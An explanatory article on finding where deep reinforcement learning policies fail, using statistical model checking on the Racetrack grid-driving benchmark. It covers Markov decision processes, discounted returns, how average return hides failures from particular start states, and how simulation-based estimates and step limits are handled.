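# Finding where deep reinforcement learning policies fail with statistical model checking

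## Policies, start states and the Racetrack example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, often a simulated one, and receives numerical rewards. Training changes its behaviour to increase these rewards. The resulting decision rule, called a policy, picks an action in every state the environment can be in. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes these decisions.

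Developers usually judge a policy by its average reward, but they cannot tell from that average which start states the policy fails from, or how often. One way to find out is statistical model checking (SMC), in which an evaluator runs the policy many times from a chosen start state and estimates the probability of failure, with a margin of error. In *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, Gros, Hermanns, Hoffmann, Klauck and Steinmetz (2020) applied SMC to neural network policies and called the combination deep statistical model checking (DSMC). They tested it on Racetrack, a grid-based driving game small enough to follow by hand.

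### The rules of Racetrack

Racetrack began as a pencil game on squared paper, and AI researchers later adopted it as a benchmark for decisions under risk. The map is a grid in which some cells are walls, some form the start line and some form the goal line. The car occupies one cell, and its velocity is a pair of integers giving the number of columns and rows it moves per step. At each step the policy picks one of nine accelerations, which adds −1, 0 or +1 to each component of the velocity.

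In each step, the acceleration first changes the velocity, and the new velocity then moves the car, according to *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model* by Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (Jani is the language in which they wrote the model). The simulator next lists the cells on the straight line between the old and new positions. The car crashes if this line hits a wall cell or leaves the grid, and wins if the line reaches a goal cell first. Either event ends the episode.

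The road is also slippery, so with a fixed probability the chosen acceleration has no effect and the car keeps its old velocity. That probability was 20% in most of the experiments in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022), the longer journal version of the 2020 paper.

For example, suppose a car is in column 4, row 2, written (4, 2), with velocity (0, 2), so it is heading straight up the map. Every cell from column 6 rightwards is wall. The policy first picks the acceleration (1, 1), which steers the car towards the wall and speeds it up. If that succeeds, the policy then picks (−1, 0) to straighten out.

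| Move | Position and velocity before | Acceleration | Does it take effect? | New velocity | Cells crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2), velocity (0, 2) | (1, 1) | Yes, probability 0.8 | (1, 3) | (4, 3), (5, 4), (5, 5) |
| 1 | (4, 2), velocity (0, 2) | (1, 1) | No, probability 0.2 | (0, 2) | (4, 3), (4, 4) |
| 2 | (5, 5), velocity (1, 3) | (−1, 0) | Yes, probability 0.8 | (0, 3) | (5, 6), (5, 7), (5, 8) |
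| 2 | (5, 5), velocity (1, 3) | (−1, 0) | No, probability 0.2 | (1, 3) | (5, 6), then the wall at (6, 7) |

The car crashes on the second move if the first acceleration works and the second does not, which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the first acceleration had failed, the car would be in column 4 with no sideways speed, and no choice on the next move could take it as far as column 6. The slippery road causes the crash on move 2, but the decision on move 1 put the car in a state where one slip is fatal. The danger depends on the car's velocity as well as its cell, because a car standing still in (5, 5) can stay there with certainty, while a car passing through at velocity (1, 3) cannot.

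Racetrack is much simpler than real driving. There is no traffic, the car's exact position is always known, and time and space come in coarse steps. Baier, Christakis and colleagues acknowledge this in *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions*, but defend the game as a laboratory where researchers can add the missing features one at a time. Gros, Groß and colleagues have since added other cars, ice, sand and broken road in *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*, a 2025 case study, and trained policies that carry over from one map to another.

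### States, policies and returns

Racetrack is an example of a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build it from a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward for each step, a discount factor $\gamma$, and transition probabilities

$$P(s' \mid s, a),$$

the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the current state is $s$ and the action is $a$. The word "Markov" refers to what this formula leaves out: how the process got to $s$ makes no difference. For Racetrack to meet that condition, a state has to contain the velocity as well as the position. The first line of the table then gives one transition probability of the model, 0.8.

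A policy $\pi$ may be random, in which case $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of picking action $a$ in state $s$. The Racetrack networks are deterministic, so one can write

$$a = \pi(s),$$

meaning that the same state always leads to the same action. With the policy fixed, the only uncertainty left is the road, and the MDP has become a purely random process, the induced Markov chain.

An episode has to begin somewhere. The start distribution $\mu$ assigns to each state $s$ the probability

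$$\mu(s) = \Pr(s_0 = s)$$

that an episode begins there. Racetrack allows several. Gros, Höller and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, started cars either on the start line or on a random free cell of the map, and either at rest or with a random velocity.

The return $G$ is the sum of the rewards over one episode, with later rewards counting less:

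$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{k-1} R_k .$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $T$ is the last step. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the smaller it is, the more the immediate rewards dominate. In the 2022 Racetrack experiments it was 0.99 and reaching the goal earned 100. A car that gets there on step 10 therefore has a return of about 91.4, and one that takes 50 steps has about 61.1. Because the intermediate steps earn nothing, only the discount gives faster cars a higher return. Discounting is more common in machine learning than in verification, where undiscounted sums are standard, as Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*.

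Because of the slippery road, two episodes from the same state can have different returns. The value of a state is the expected return from it under the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left( G \mid s_0 = s \right).$$

Weighting these values by the start distribution gives the average return,

$$V^{\pi}(\mu) = \sum_{s} \mu(s)\, V^{\pi}(s).$$

Training tries to raise this quantity. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) likewise defines the objective of reinforcement learning as an expected discounted sum of rewards, with the first state drawn from a start distribution. An average return is therefore hard to interpret unless one knows which start distribution $\mu$ was used. In the 2022 study, Gros and colleagues warn against comparing the final training returns of a policy that always started on the start line with those of a policy that started anywhere, because random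 starts are often closer to the goal, so the episodes are shorter and discounting reduces the return less.

The Racetrack studies raise the average return with deep Q-learning. The method works with Q-values: $Q(s, a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The network takes fifteen numbers as input (position, velocity, the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of the distance to the goal) and puts out nine Q-values, one per acceleration. The policy is whichever acceleration has the highest output. During training the car mostly follows the current network and now and then takes a random action, so that it also tries moves the network rates poorly. The program stores each move as a state, an action, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. It then draws stored moves at random and adjusts the network's weights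 $\theta$ to shrink the squared error

$$\left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta'}(s', a') - Q_{\theta}(s, a) \right)^2 .$$

The weights $\theta'$ belong to an older copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting with every update. The estimate for a move should equal its reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next move. If a move ends the episode, the target is the reward alone, so reliable estimates tend to form first beside the goal and the walls and then spread backwards.

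### Rewards and properties

Designers choose the rewards for a training run largely for how well the network learns. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty for a crash was between 20 and 50 points. With heavier penalties, the trained policies stood still or drove in circles, which earns zero and is better than a drive that will probably end in a wall. With lighter penalties, they crashed quickly. In the earlier comparison with imitation learning, Gros and colleagues had tried a small penalty for every step, which rewards speed, but training then hardly converged.

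An evaluator usually wants to know something simpler. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) aim to maximize the probability of reaching the goal in Racetrack. Without a discount, a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else would match that aim exactly, because the value of a state would be the probability of reaching the goal from it. But arriving sooner would then earn no extra reward, and on a large map a learner may train for a very long time before it receives its first positive reward. So they too trained with a substitute reward, 100 for reaching the goal and −20 for hitting a wall.

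Training to maximise expected discounted return can favour a policy that crashes more often. Suppose that from some start state a fast policy reaches the goal on step 10 with probability 0.9 and crashes on step 10 with probability 0.1, while a cautious policy always reaches the goal, on step 50. With a crash penalty of 50 and a discount factor of 0.99, the fast policy has an expected return of about 77.6 and the cautious one 61.1, so training favours the fast policy. The penalty would have to exceed about 231 to reverse the order, well outside the range that worked in practice.

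Evaluators therefore state what they want separately, as a property: a precise statement about an episode that is either true or false of it. Gros and colleagues used two in the 2022 study, written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

- $\Diamond\, \mathit{crashed}$, "eventually crashed", is true of an episode if the car crashes at any point.
- $\neg \mathit{crashed}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{goal}$, "not crashed until goal", is true if the car reaches the goal and has not crashed on the way.

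The first describes the bad event itself, so its probability is the failure probability of a policy that is supposed never to crash. The second describes success, and here the failure probability from a start state $s$ is

$$p_{\mathrm{fail}}(s) = 1 - \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\left( \neg \mathit{crashed}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{goal} \mid s_0 = s \right).$$

The probability of crashing and the probability of failing to reach the goal can differ a good deal. If 70 of 100 episodes end at the goal, 10 end in a wall and in the other 20 the car circles forever, the estimated crash probability is 0.10 but the estimated probability of failing to reach the goal is 0.30. Heavy crash penalties produced cars that circled like this, and an evaluator who checked only for crashes would rate such a policy highly even if it never reached the goal. Neither property is discounted, so a crash on step 200 counts as much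 as a crash on step 2, although the later crash reduces the return far less.

The same separation between reward and safety rules appears outside grid worlds. In *ROVER* (2025), a study of checking robot policies against the kind of rules a regulator might set, researchers trained a policy to drive a circuit in the video game Mario Kart. Its reward was the sum of four terms, for passing checkpoints, continuing to move, staying on the road and achieving a short lap time. They wrote the safety rules separately and checked them on 100 recorded runs of the trained policy.

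### Estimating a failure probability from runs

Checking a property over many runs is the core of SMC. The evaluator fixes a start state and lets the policy drive until the property is settled, then does it again from the same state with fresh random slips of the road. After $n$ runs, of which $k$ were failures, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{k}{n}.$$

If 3,200 of 20,000 runs fail, the estimate is 0.16. Another 20,000 runs would give a slightly different count, so the result of SMC includes an interval around the estimate and a confidence level, typically 95%, as Budde and colleagues describe. The method also works for returns, using the average return instead of the share of failures, though stating the error then takes more care. It needs only the policy's action in each state that comes up, so a neural network poses no special difficulty. In the 2022 Racetrack study, Gros and colleagues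 asked for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence and cut off every run at 10,000 steps so that a car driving in circles could not keep the simulation going forever.

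## Why a good average return can hide failures

The average return weights the value of each start state by the probability that an episode begins there. In Racetrack each of these values has only two terms, because a drive earns something only if it ends at the goal or in a wall:

$$V^{\pi}(\mu) = \sum_{s} \mu(s)\,\Big[\, p_{\mathrm{goal}}(s)\, g(s) - p_{\mathrm{crash}}(s)\, c(s) \,\Big].$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{goal}}(s)$ and $p_{\mathrm{crash}}(s)$ are the probabilities of reaching the goal and of crashing from start state $s$. The factor $g(s)$ is the average discounted reward of the drives that reach the goal, and $c(s)$ is the average discounted penalty of the drives that crash.

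An evaluator cannot work out the failure probability of a single start state from the average return. Good start states can outweigh bad ones in the average. The reward penalty for crashing may also be smaller than the evaluator would accept, and the weights $\mu(s)$ may not match how often episodes begin in each state once the policy is in use.

### Good start states can outweigh bad ones

Suppose there are 100 equally likely start states, reaching the goal earns 100, a crash costs 50, and there is no discount. Policy A reaches the goal with probability 0.9 from every start state and crashes otherwise. Policy B always reaches the goal from 95 of the start states and always crashes from the other five. Their average returns are

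$$V_A = 0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 50 = 85, \qquad V_B = \frac{95 \times 100 - 5 \times 50}{100} = 92.5 .$$

A developer who compares these two numbers picks B. The choice is defensible, since B also crashes less often overall, but the developer does not learn that B crashes every time from five start states. A third policy, C, crashes with probability 0.05 from every start state but has exactly the same average return as B, so average return cannot distinguish them.

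| Policy | Average return | Overall failure probability | Failure probability from the worst start state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 92.5 | 5% | 100% |
| C | 92.5 | 5% | 5% |

Gros and colleagues saw something similar in their 2022 Racetrack study. They trained a network on Barto-big, a map of 30 by 33 cells, starting each episode at rest in a random free cell. According to the learning curve, the network performed best after 90,000 episodes, slightly better than after 70,000. They used DSMC to estimate, for both versions, the probability of reaching the goal from each cell. The extra 20,000 episodes had raised this probability overall, but in an area near the start of the map it had dropped below 0.25.

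Because the overall goal probability rose along with the return, a badly chosen reward cannot explain this result. The gains elsewhere outweighed the loss, which takes little improvement when the affected area is small. If the goal probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 in an area holding 5% of the start probability, an improvement of 3.7 percentage points over the rest of the map makes up for it. One plausible cause of such a loss is that all states share one set of network weights, so an update that helps in one place can do damage in another. The experiment compares two snapshots from one learning curve, so it shows that a policy can get better on average and much worse locally, but not how often that happens.

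*DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) says that average reward "may average out poor local behavior" and gives the example of a child running in front of a car. This concern led to a retraining method of the same name.

Local failures of this kind also occur outside Racetrack. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) describes a navigation task in which an agent crosses a square to reach a corner and has to avoid a pitfall in the middle. The original neural network had a mean return of 16.6. Replacing it with a set of simple linear rules, each responsible for one part of the square, lowered the mean return to a still respectable 12.7, but the simplified policy failed to avoid the pitfall from several states around it. The standard deviation rose from 3.1 to 8.4, which hinted at a problem but did not show where it was.

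Averaging over decisions instead of start states causes the same problem. Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023), in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, trained networks to imitate a slower expert policy in Pac-Man and in Frozen Lake, a game in which a robot crosses slippery ice with holes in it. They point out that a network can agree with the expert almost everywhere and still choose wrongly when it matters most. For example, a network that agrees with the expert 99% of the time can still fail if its one wrong move is next to a hole on the only path to the target. They therefore used SMC to estimate the reward the network would collect.

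### The reward puts a price on crashing

The fast and cautious policies compared earlier showed that discounting can favour a policy that crashes more. It is possible to work out exactly how much crash risk a shorter drive is worth. Let a risky route end on step $n$, in a crash with probability $p$ and at the goal otherwise. A safe route always reaches the goal, but $d$ steps later. With a reward of 100 for the goal and a penalty of 50 for a crash, the two routes have the same expected return when

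$$100\,\gamma^{\,n-1+d} = \gamma^{\,n-1}\big(100(1-p) - 50p\big).$$

The factor $\gamma^{\,n-1}$ cancels, so the length of the risky route does not matter, only the length of the detour. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{100\,(1-\gamma^{d})}{150} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(1-\gamma^{d}).$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and a detour of 50 steps, $\gamma^{50}$ is about 0.605 and $p$ is about 0.263. A policy that maximises expected return will therefore choose the risky route whenever the chance of crashing on it is below about 26%. This break-even risk is lower for shorter detours, but it is still 6.4% for a detour of ten steps. For the 50-step detour, it rises to 33% if the crash penalty is 20, the lightest in the 2022 study. If the car crashes some steps before it would have reached the goal, the penalty is discounted less and the break-even risk is slightly lower.

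Removing the discount reduces the break-even risk to zero, but return and failure probability can still disagree because a policy can also fail by standing still. An episode returns 100 if the policy reaches the goal, 0 if it stands still, and −50 if it crashes. A policy that stands still in 30% of episodes and otherwise reaches the goal has an undiscounted average return of 70, while a policy that crashes in 25% of episodes and otherwise reaches the goal averages 62.5. The first policy has the higher return, although it reaches the goal in only 70% of episodes, compared with 75% for the second.

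Reward functions in published research on autonomous driving can favour policies that crash very often. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports a calculation much like the one above, with staying put as the safe alternative. For each reward function, the researchers worked out how many kilometres per collision a car would have to manage before driving scored better than not moving. Of the nine functions that allowed the calculation, even the most cautious would score driving above staying put for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. That estimate is rough, but only an enormous error in it would change the conclusion that all nine functions favour driving more dangerous than a drunk teenager's over not moving.

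A poor return can be as hard to interpret as a good one. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that runs SMC on any simulator with the Gymnasium interface, the usual standard in reinforcement learning. One of the test policies had to cross a small grid with three moving obstacles, earning up to 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. Its discounted return was only 0.14, yet it reached the goal in 49% of episodes and its estimated collision probability was zero. In many of the remaining episodes, it stood still until time ran out. A policy that rushed to the goal and hit an obstacle a little over 40% of the time would have had about the same return. In the same tests, a policy for driving a car out of a valley reached the top every time, but its discounted return was 41 out of 100, largely because the reward was discounted over a climb of about 81 steps.

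### Start states can be more common in use than in evaluation

Policy B's average return depends on how often episodes begin in its five bad start states. If $w$ is the share of episodes that begin in any of them, the average return is $100 - 150w$, which is 92.5 at 5% and 40 at 40%. Policy A averages 85 whatever the share, so it has the higher average once $w$ passes 10%, even if neither policy changes.

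The mismatch is most extreme when training and evaluation leave out some start states. Gros and colleagues demonstrated this on a map called Ring, where two routes lead to the goal. They trained one policy with every episode beginning on the start line and another with episodes beginning anywhere on the map. With starts only from the start line, a car first reached the goal after about 17,000 episodes. It happened to take the bottom route, and training strongly favoured that route from then on. The policy never learned to drive on the top part of the map. The learning curves did not show this gap, or that starting episodes anywhere fixed it, but both were clear once DSMC had covered the whole map.

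Whether the gap is a defect depends on how the car will be used. The missing skill does no harm if the car always begins on the start line and the bottom route keeps it away from the top, but it matters a great deal if a person can set the car down anywhere or hand over control in the middle of a drive. Gros and colleagues chose Ring because the effect was most striking there, so the size of the gap is not typical of Racetrack maps. Other conditions, such as how slippery the road is, can also change, and an average return measured under the old conditions may then no longer apply.

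### A training curve may not show the average return

Developers may not know the policy's true average return, because they often estimate it from the training curve, which plots the returns of recent training episodes. Those episodes include random actions the learner takes to explore. There may be only a few episodes, and the policy keeps changing as they accumulate, so the plotted value mixes the results of several policies.

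To see how much this matters, Gros and colleagues paused training after every learning step and used PyDSMC to measure the current policy in separate episodes without exploration. They did this for single training runs on Racetrack and on MinigridSafe, a grid navigation task. They also trained with ten random seeds on those two tasks and on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The training curves differed substantially from the separate measurements, and each lay mostly outside the other's 95% confidence interval. Plotting the lowest and highest values across the ten seeds, another common practice, did not help.

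The curves were also a poor guide to which version of the policy to keep. Developers commonly save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and use the one with the highest training return. In the single runs on Racetrack and MinigridSafe, the training curve peaked at a different time from the measured return, and the checkpoint chosen from the curve was substantially worse than the best one.

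Gros and colleagues mention in a footnote that they looked for cases in which the training curve was accurate enough and found some, which they describe as rare. They do not give a rate, and they were presenting a tool that addresses the problem, so an independent test is useful. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) ran one on a larger scale in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, training policies on seven simulated control tasks with 30 random seeds each. They approximated the true average return by running every version of every policy from the same 500 start states. They then compared choosing the last version, the one with the best recent training episodes, and the one that did best in a few separate validation episodes.

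Excluding ties, choosing by validation gave a better policy than choosing from training data in 75% of comparisons when the latest policy was close to its earlier peak, and in 92% when performance had slipped badly. Validation used only five episodes per check and added about a fifth to the learning effort. But choosing from training data was often good enough. Echevarrieta and colleagues scored each choice from 0, the worst policy seen so far, to 1, the best. They split training into three phases, which gave 21 combinations of task and phase, and in 20 of them the median score of the training-based choice was above 0.75. Choosing the wrong checkpoint was therefore a common mistake on these tasks, but usually not a disastrous one. Echevarrieta and colleagues also warn that smoothing a curve, as many papers do, can remove the peak a developer is looking for.

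Occasionally the gap is very large. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a run with a four-legged robot in which the training log showed a return of 2,715 after 688,000 steps, but the final policy's return was −628 in a separate test. The two figures come from different moments in training, so the policy may have deteriorated in between, but a developer who trusted the logged figure would have badly misjudged the final policy.

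Separate test episodes easily fix this problem, but they only improve the estimate of $V^{\pi}(\mu)$, which still doesn't distinguish policy B from policy C.

### What a good average does rule out

A low overall failure probability does limit how large a hidden problem can be. Write the overall failure probability as

$$\bar p = \sum_s \mu(s)\, p_{\mathrm{fail}}(s).$$

The start states from which the policy fails with probability at least $t$ contribute at least $t$ times their combined start probability to this sum. Their share therefore satisfies

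$$\mu\big(\{s : p_{\mathrm{fail}}(s) \ge t\}\big) \le \frac{\bar p}{t},$$

which is a case of Markov's inequality. If $\bar p$ is 1%, then at most 1% of the start probability can lie on states from which the policy always fails. At most 2% can lie on states from which it fails at least half the time, and at most 10% on states from which it fails at least one time in ten.

An average return gives a similar but looser limit. In Racetrack, a successful drive earns at most 100 and a failed drive at most zero, so $V^{\pi}(\mu) \le 100(1-\bar p)$. An average return of 92.5 therefore implies an overall failure probability of at most 7.5%. On a long track, discounting makes this limit nearly useless. A policy that always reaches the goal on step 50 has a return of 61.1, which implies only that it fails at most 38.9% of the time.

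These inequalities bound the size of a weak region but not the probability of failure within it. The policy could fail every time in that 1%, which over a million episodes would mean 10,000 failures, all from the same few start states.

The bound also concerns start probability, not the number of states. The Barto-big model has millions of states, counting velocities, but its training episodes began with the car at rest, so every state with the car already moving had a start probability of zero. A policy could fail from all of those states without breaking the bound, provided its drives from rest seldom passed through them.

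The limit is looser if the start distribution changes between evaluation and use. If no start state is more than $k$ times as common in use as in evaluation, the failure probability in use is at most $k\bar p$. With $\bar p = 1\%$ and $k = 10$, it is at most 10%. If a start state occurs in use but was never included in the evaluation, as on the Ring map, no value of $k$ is large enough and the limit doesn't apply.

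### If the reward and the start distribution are right

For a single choice between finished policies, average return is largely sufficient if the reward reflects how bad a crash is, the start distribution is the true one, and the return is measured properly. For that choice, the problems described above come largely from getting these inputs wrong. If the 100 start states are equally likely and a crash is equally bad wherever it happens, B is a better policy than A, and rejecting B because of its five bad start states means accepting twice as many crashes.

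But developers rarely have to take a policy or leave it. Suppose they know which five start states B fails from. They can then let A drive from those five and B from the other 95. The average return becomes

$$\frac{95 \times 100 + 5 \times 85}{100} = 99.25,$$

and the overall failure probability falls from 5% to 0.5%. Even someone who cares only about the average does better by knowing the individual values behind it. They could also keep B away from the five start states, or train it further there. With policy C none of this would help, because C has no particular start state to avoid.

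The two policies also distribute risk differently. If each start state is the home address of one customer of a driverless taxi service, five of B's customers crash on every trip, while each of C's customers has a 5% risk. Many people would see this as a reason to prefer C. But no rewards for reaching the goal and for crashing can make C score higher than B, because the two policies reach the goal equally often and crash equally often. The reward would have to depend on where the episode began, and the designer would already need to care about individual start states to set it that way.

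The defender's conditions are also hard to meet. Designers choose rewards partly for how well a network learns from them, as with the Racetrack penalties, and they often have to guess the true start distribution before a policy is in use. The objection is strongest where a simulator's start distribution closely matches the real one and failures do little harm, as in many games. It is much weaker for a robot whose owner will decide where to switch it on.

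### Bad episodes and bad start states

Researchers who distrust averages often look at the worst episodes instead. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) proposes comparing policies by the distribution of their episode returns, and *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) uses a measure from finance, conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. For an episode cost $C$ whose quantile function is $F_C^{-1}$, the CVaR of the worst tenth is

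$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) = \frac{1}{0.1}\int_{0.9}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\, du .$$

Tetteh and Fleming explain why conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes, can differ sharply from the mean. If a policy has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten, its mean cost is 10, well within a safety budget of 25. The CVaR of the worst tenth is 100, four times the budget.

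They found such policies when they tested five standard algorithms for safe reinforcement learning on navigation tasks where a robot must avoid hazards, with 100 test episodes for each trained policy. One algorithm, constrained policy optimization, kept the mean cost on the task PointGoal1 down to 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. Its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms. No policy in this comparison kept the average cost of its worst tenth within the budget. Each worst-tenth average comes from ten episodes per policy and at most four training runs, so the exact values are uncertain, but most were at least five times the budget.

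A bad tail of episodes is still not the same thing as a bad set of start states. With start states drawn at random, B and C both produce a return of 100 in 95% of episodes and −50 in 5%. Their return distributions are identical, and so is every statistic computed from them. For both, the worst tenth of episodes consists half of crashes and half of successes and has an average return of 25. The difference appears only when the variance is split by start state:

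$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid s_0)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid s_0]\big).$$

The first term measures luck within episodes from the same start state, and the second measures differences between start states. The total is 1,068.75 for both policies, but it comes entirely from luck for C and entirely from the start state for B.

Tetteh and Fleming's tests drew a new arrangement of hazards for every episode, so their results cannot show whether a high-cost episode came from a hard arrangement or from bad luck. If nothing random happens after the start, a start state that leads to failure once will do so every time. Racetrack's road is slippery, however, so an evaluator has to run the policy repeatedly from the same start state to tell a bad start state from bad luck. Twenty runs of B from one of its bad start states end in 20 crashes, while 20 runs of C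 from any start state end in one crash on average.

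## How a trained policy is checked by simulation

Simulating repeated runs of an MDP from one start state requires something to choose the actions, because chance alone doesn't decide each step. DSMC leaves every choice to the trained network. Many statistical model checkers choose at random instead. PRISM, a widely used one, picks uniformly among the available actions and displays a warning, according to its manual page *Statistical Model Checking*. On Racetrack, random choice gives a useless answer, since a car that accelerates at random almost never arrives. In the 2022 study, Gros and colleagues put its probability of reaching the goal below 0.1 everywhere except directly at the goal line.

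### The network as an action oracle

Gros and colleagues treat the network as a black box, a function

$$\pi : S \to A$$

that takes a state and returns an action. They call it an action oracle. The model checker calls this function whenever the model needs a decision and never examines the weights inside it, so the same procedure works for a random forest or a hand-written rule.

A model may not allow every action in every state. Let $A(s)$ be the set of actions available in state $s$. The network has one output for each action in the full action set $A$, and its highest output may belong to an action outside $A(s)$. Gros and colleagues call such a state stalled. They add a new action † and a new state ‡ to the model so that the run can continue. The action † replaces any invalid choice and leads to ‡ with certainty. Since † is the only action available in ‡, the run then stays there.

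The network and the extended MDP together define the induced Markov chain. From any original state $s$, its transition probabilities are

$$
P_\pi(s' \mid s) =
\begin{cases}
P(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) & \text{if } \pi(s) \in A(s),\\
1 & \text{if } \pi(s) \notin A(s) \text{ and } s' = \ddagger,\\
0 & \text{if } \pi(s) \notin A(s) \text{ and } s' \neq \ddagger,
\end{cases}
$$

and $P_\pi(\ddagger \mid \ddagger) = 1$. The left-hand side no longer contains an action, because the network has fixed one for every state.

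Gros and colleagues let a run stall when the network picks an action the model forbids, because they regard an invalid choice as a sign of a poor policy and wanted the analysis to expose it. Taking the highest-rated allowed action instead would avoid stalling. Suppose a version of Racetrack forbade accelerations that took the car above a certain speed, and a network drove perfectly except in one fast corner, where it always picked a forbidden acceleration. If 4% of drives pass through that corner, the goal probability in the induced chain is 96%. With forbidden actions replaced, it could be as high as 100%, but that figure would be misleading unless the software in the real car also replaced them.

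Whether stalling counts as a failure depends on the property. The state ‡ is neither a wall nor the goal, so a stalled run violates "not crashed until goal". An evaluator who estimates only the crash probability, however, will count that run as safe. Gros and colleagues suggest checking the risk of stalling as a separate property. Stalling cannot occur in their Racetrack model because all nine accelerations are available throughout the drive.

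### The simulation loop

The Racetrack studies used a statistical model checker called modes. Budde, D’Argenio and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events*, set out its simulation loop for MDPs. With a network in charge and a step limit, the procedure for one start state is as follows:

1. Put the model in the start state.
2. Check whether the current state settles the property, for example because the car has crashed or reached the goal. If it does, record the result and end the run.
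3. If the run has reached the step limit, end it and record that it was cut off.
4. Pass the current state to the network and take the action it returns.
5. Draw the next state at random, using the transition probabilities for that action, and go back to step 2.

The evaluator repeats this process from the same start state until it has enough runs for the required error and confidence, then calculates the share of runs that failed, as before.

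In the earlier example, the car was in (4, 2) with velocity (0, 2) and the policy picked (1, 1). The simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the acceleration takes effect if the number is below 0.8. A draw of 0.35 puts the car in (5, 5) with velocity (1, 3). The policy then picks (−1, 0), but the next draw is 0.91, so the acceleration fails, the car hits the wall, and the run counts as a failure. In the next run, the first draw might be 0.87, which keeps the car in column 4, and the run continues. The simulator visits only the few states on each run and does not need to list the millions of states in the model.

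The estimate holds only for that one start state. To draw a map of the track, Gros and colleagues repeated the procedure for every cell with the car starting at rest, so the results do not cover cars that enter a cell at speed.

### Runs that reach the step limit

It isn't obvious how to count a run that the 2022 study's limit of 10,000 steps cut off, because the car might have crashed or reached the goal later. Let $\hat c$ be the share of runs that crashed and $\hat u$ the share that the simulator cut off, and suppose that all other runs reached the goal. Leaving sampling error aside, the probability $p$ of ever crashing satisfies

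$$\hat c \le p \le \hat c + \hat u .$$

The probability of never reaching the goal lies in the same range. If an evaluator assumes that nothing more would have happened in the cut-off runs, the estimated crash probability is at the bottom of the range and the estimated probability of never reaching the goal is at the top. The step limit can therefore lead the evaluator to underestimate the first probability and overestimate the second.

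This assumption is correct for a car that stands still and always picks the acceleration (0, 0), since it will never crash or reach the goal. It is badly wrong for a car that circles the track and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of crashing at each step. That car is certain to crash eventually, but its estimated crash probability is about 0.39 with a limit of 10,000 steps and 0.005 with a limit of 100, because most runs reach the limit before crashing. The estimated probability of missing the goal is correctly 1 for both cars at either limit.

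A limit that is too short causes the opposite error. A cautious policy that always reaches the goal on step 50 fails every time if the simulator stops it at step 40.

The evaluator can remove the ambiguity by writing the limit into the property, as in "reaches the goal within 10,000 steps without crashing". Every run then has a definite result by step 10,000. Gros and colleagues mention the probability of reaching the goal within such a limit as another property of interest. Some software supports only properties with a step limit. For example, MASA, another checking library, evaluates every property over a finite number of steps, according to its documentation page *Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL)*.

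Tools treat unfinished runs differently, so identical runs can lead to different reports. PRISM also has a default limit of 10,000 steps, but it reports an error if the property is still undecided on any run. Momba, the Python library that contains part of the MoGym toolbox, by default treats a run as ended when it reaches the maximum length.

Budde and colleagues describe another safeguard in modes. If a run returns to an earlier state through steps that were all certain, it will repeat that loop forever, so modes can stop it and record that it did not reach the goal. This check does not catch a car circling on a slippery road, because the car's steps are not certain. A limit on run length is unnecessary in models where every run ends. One set of benchmark settings for modes switches the limit off, describing it as "more of a model debugging feature".

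Simulators with the Gymnasium interface signal when a time limit ends an episode. Gymnasium's reference page *Env* defines "terminated" to mean that the episode reached an end that belongs to the task, such as the goal, and "truncated" to mean that something outside the task stopped it, typically a time limit. A simulator may also report "truncated" when a robot leaves the permitted area, so a truncated episode is not always harmless idling.

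In the grid task from the PyDSMC tests, Gros and colleagues counted an episode as a collision if its final reward was −1. Episodes in which the policy stood still until time ran out therefore counted as failures only under "reaches the goal". The episode lengths suggest that nearly all the failures were of this kind. The average episode lasted 112 steps, and the reward formula suggests a limit of 144. If the 51% of episodes that missed the goal all lasted 144 steps, the successful ones averaged about 79. That would give an undiscounted return of about 0.25, which matches the measured value.

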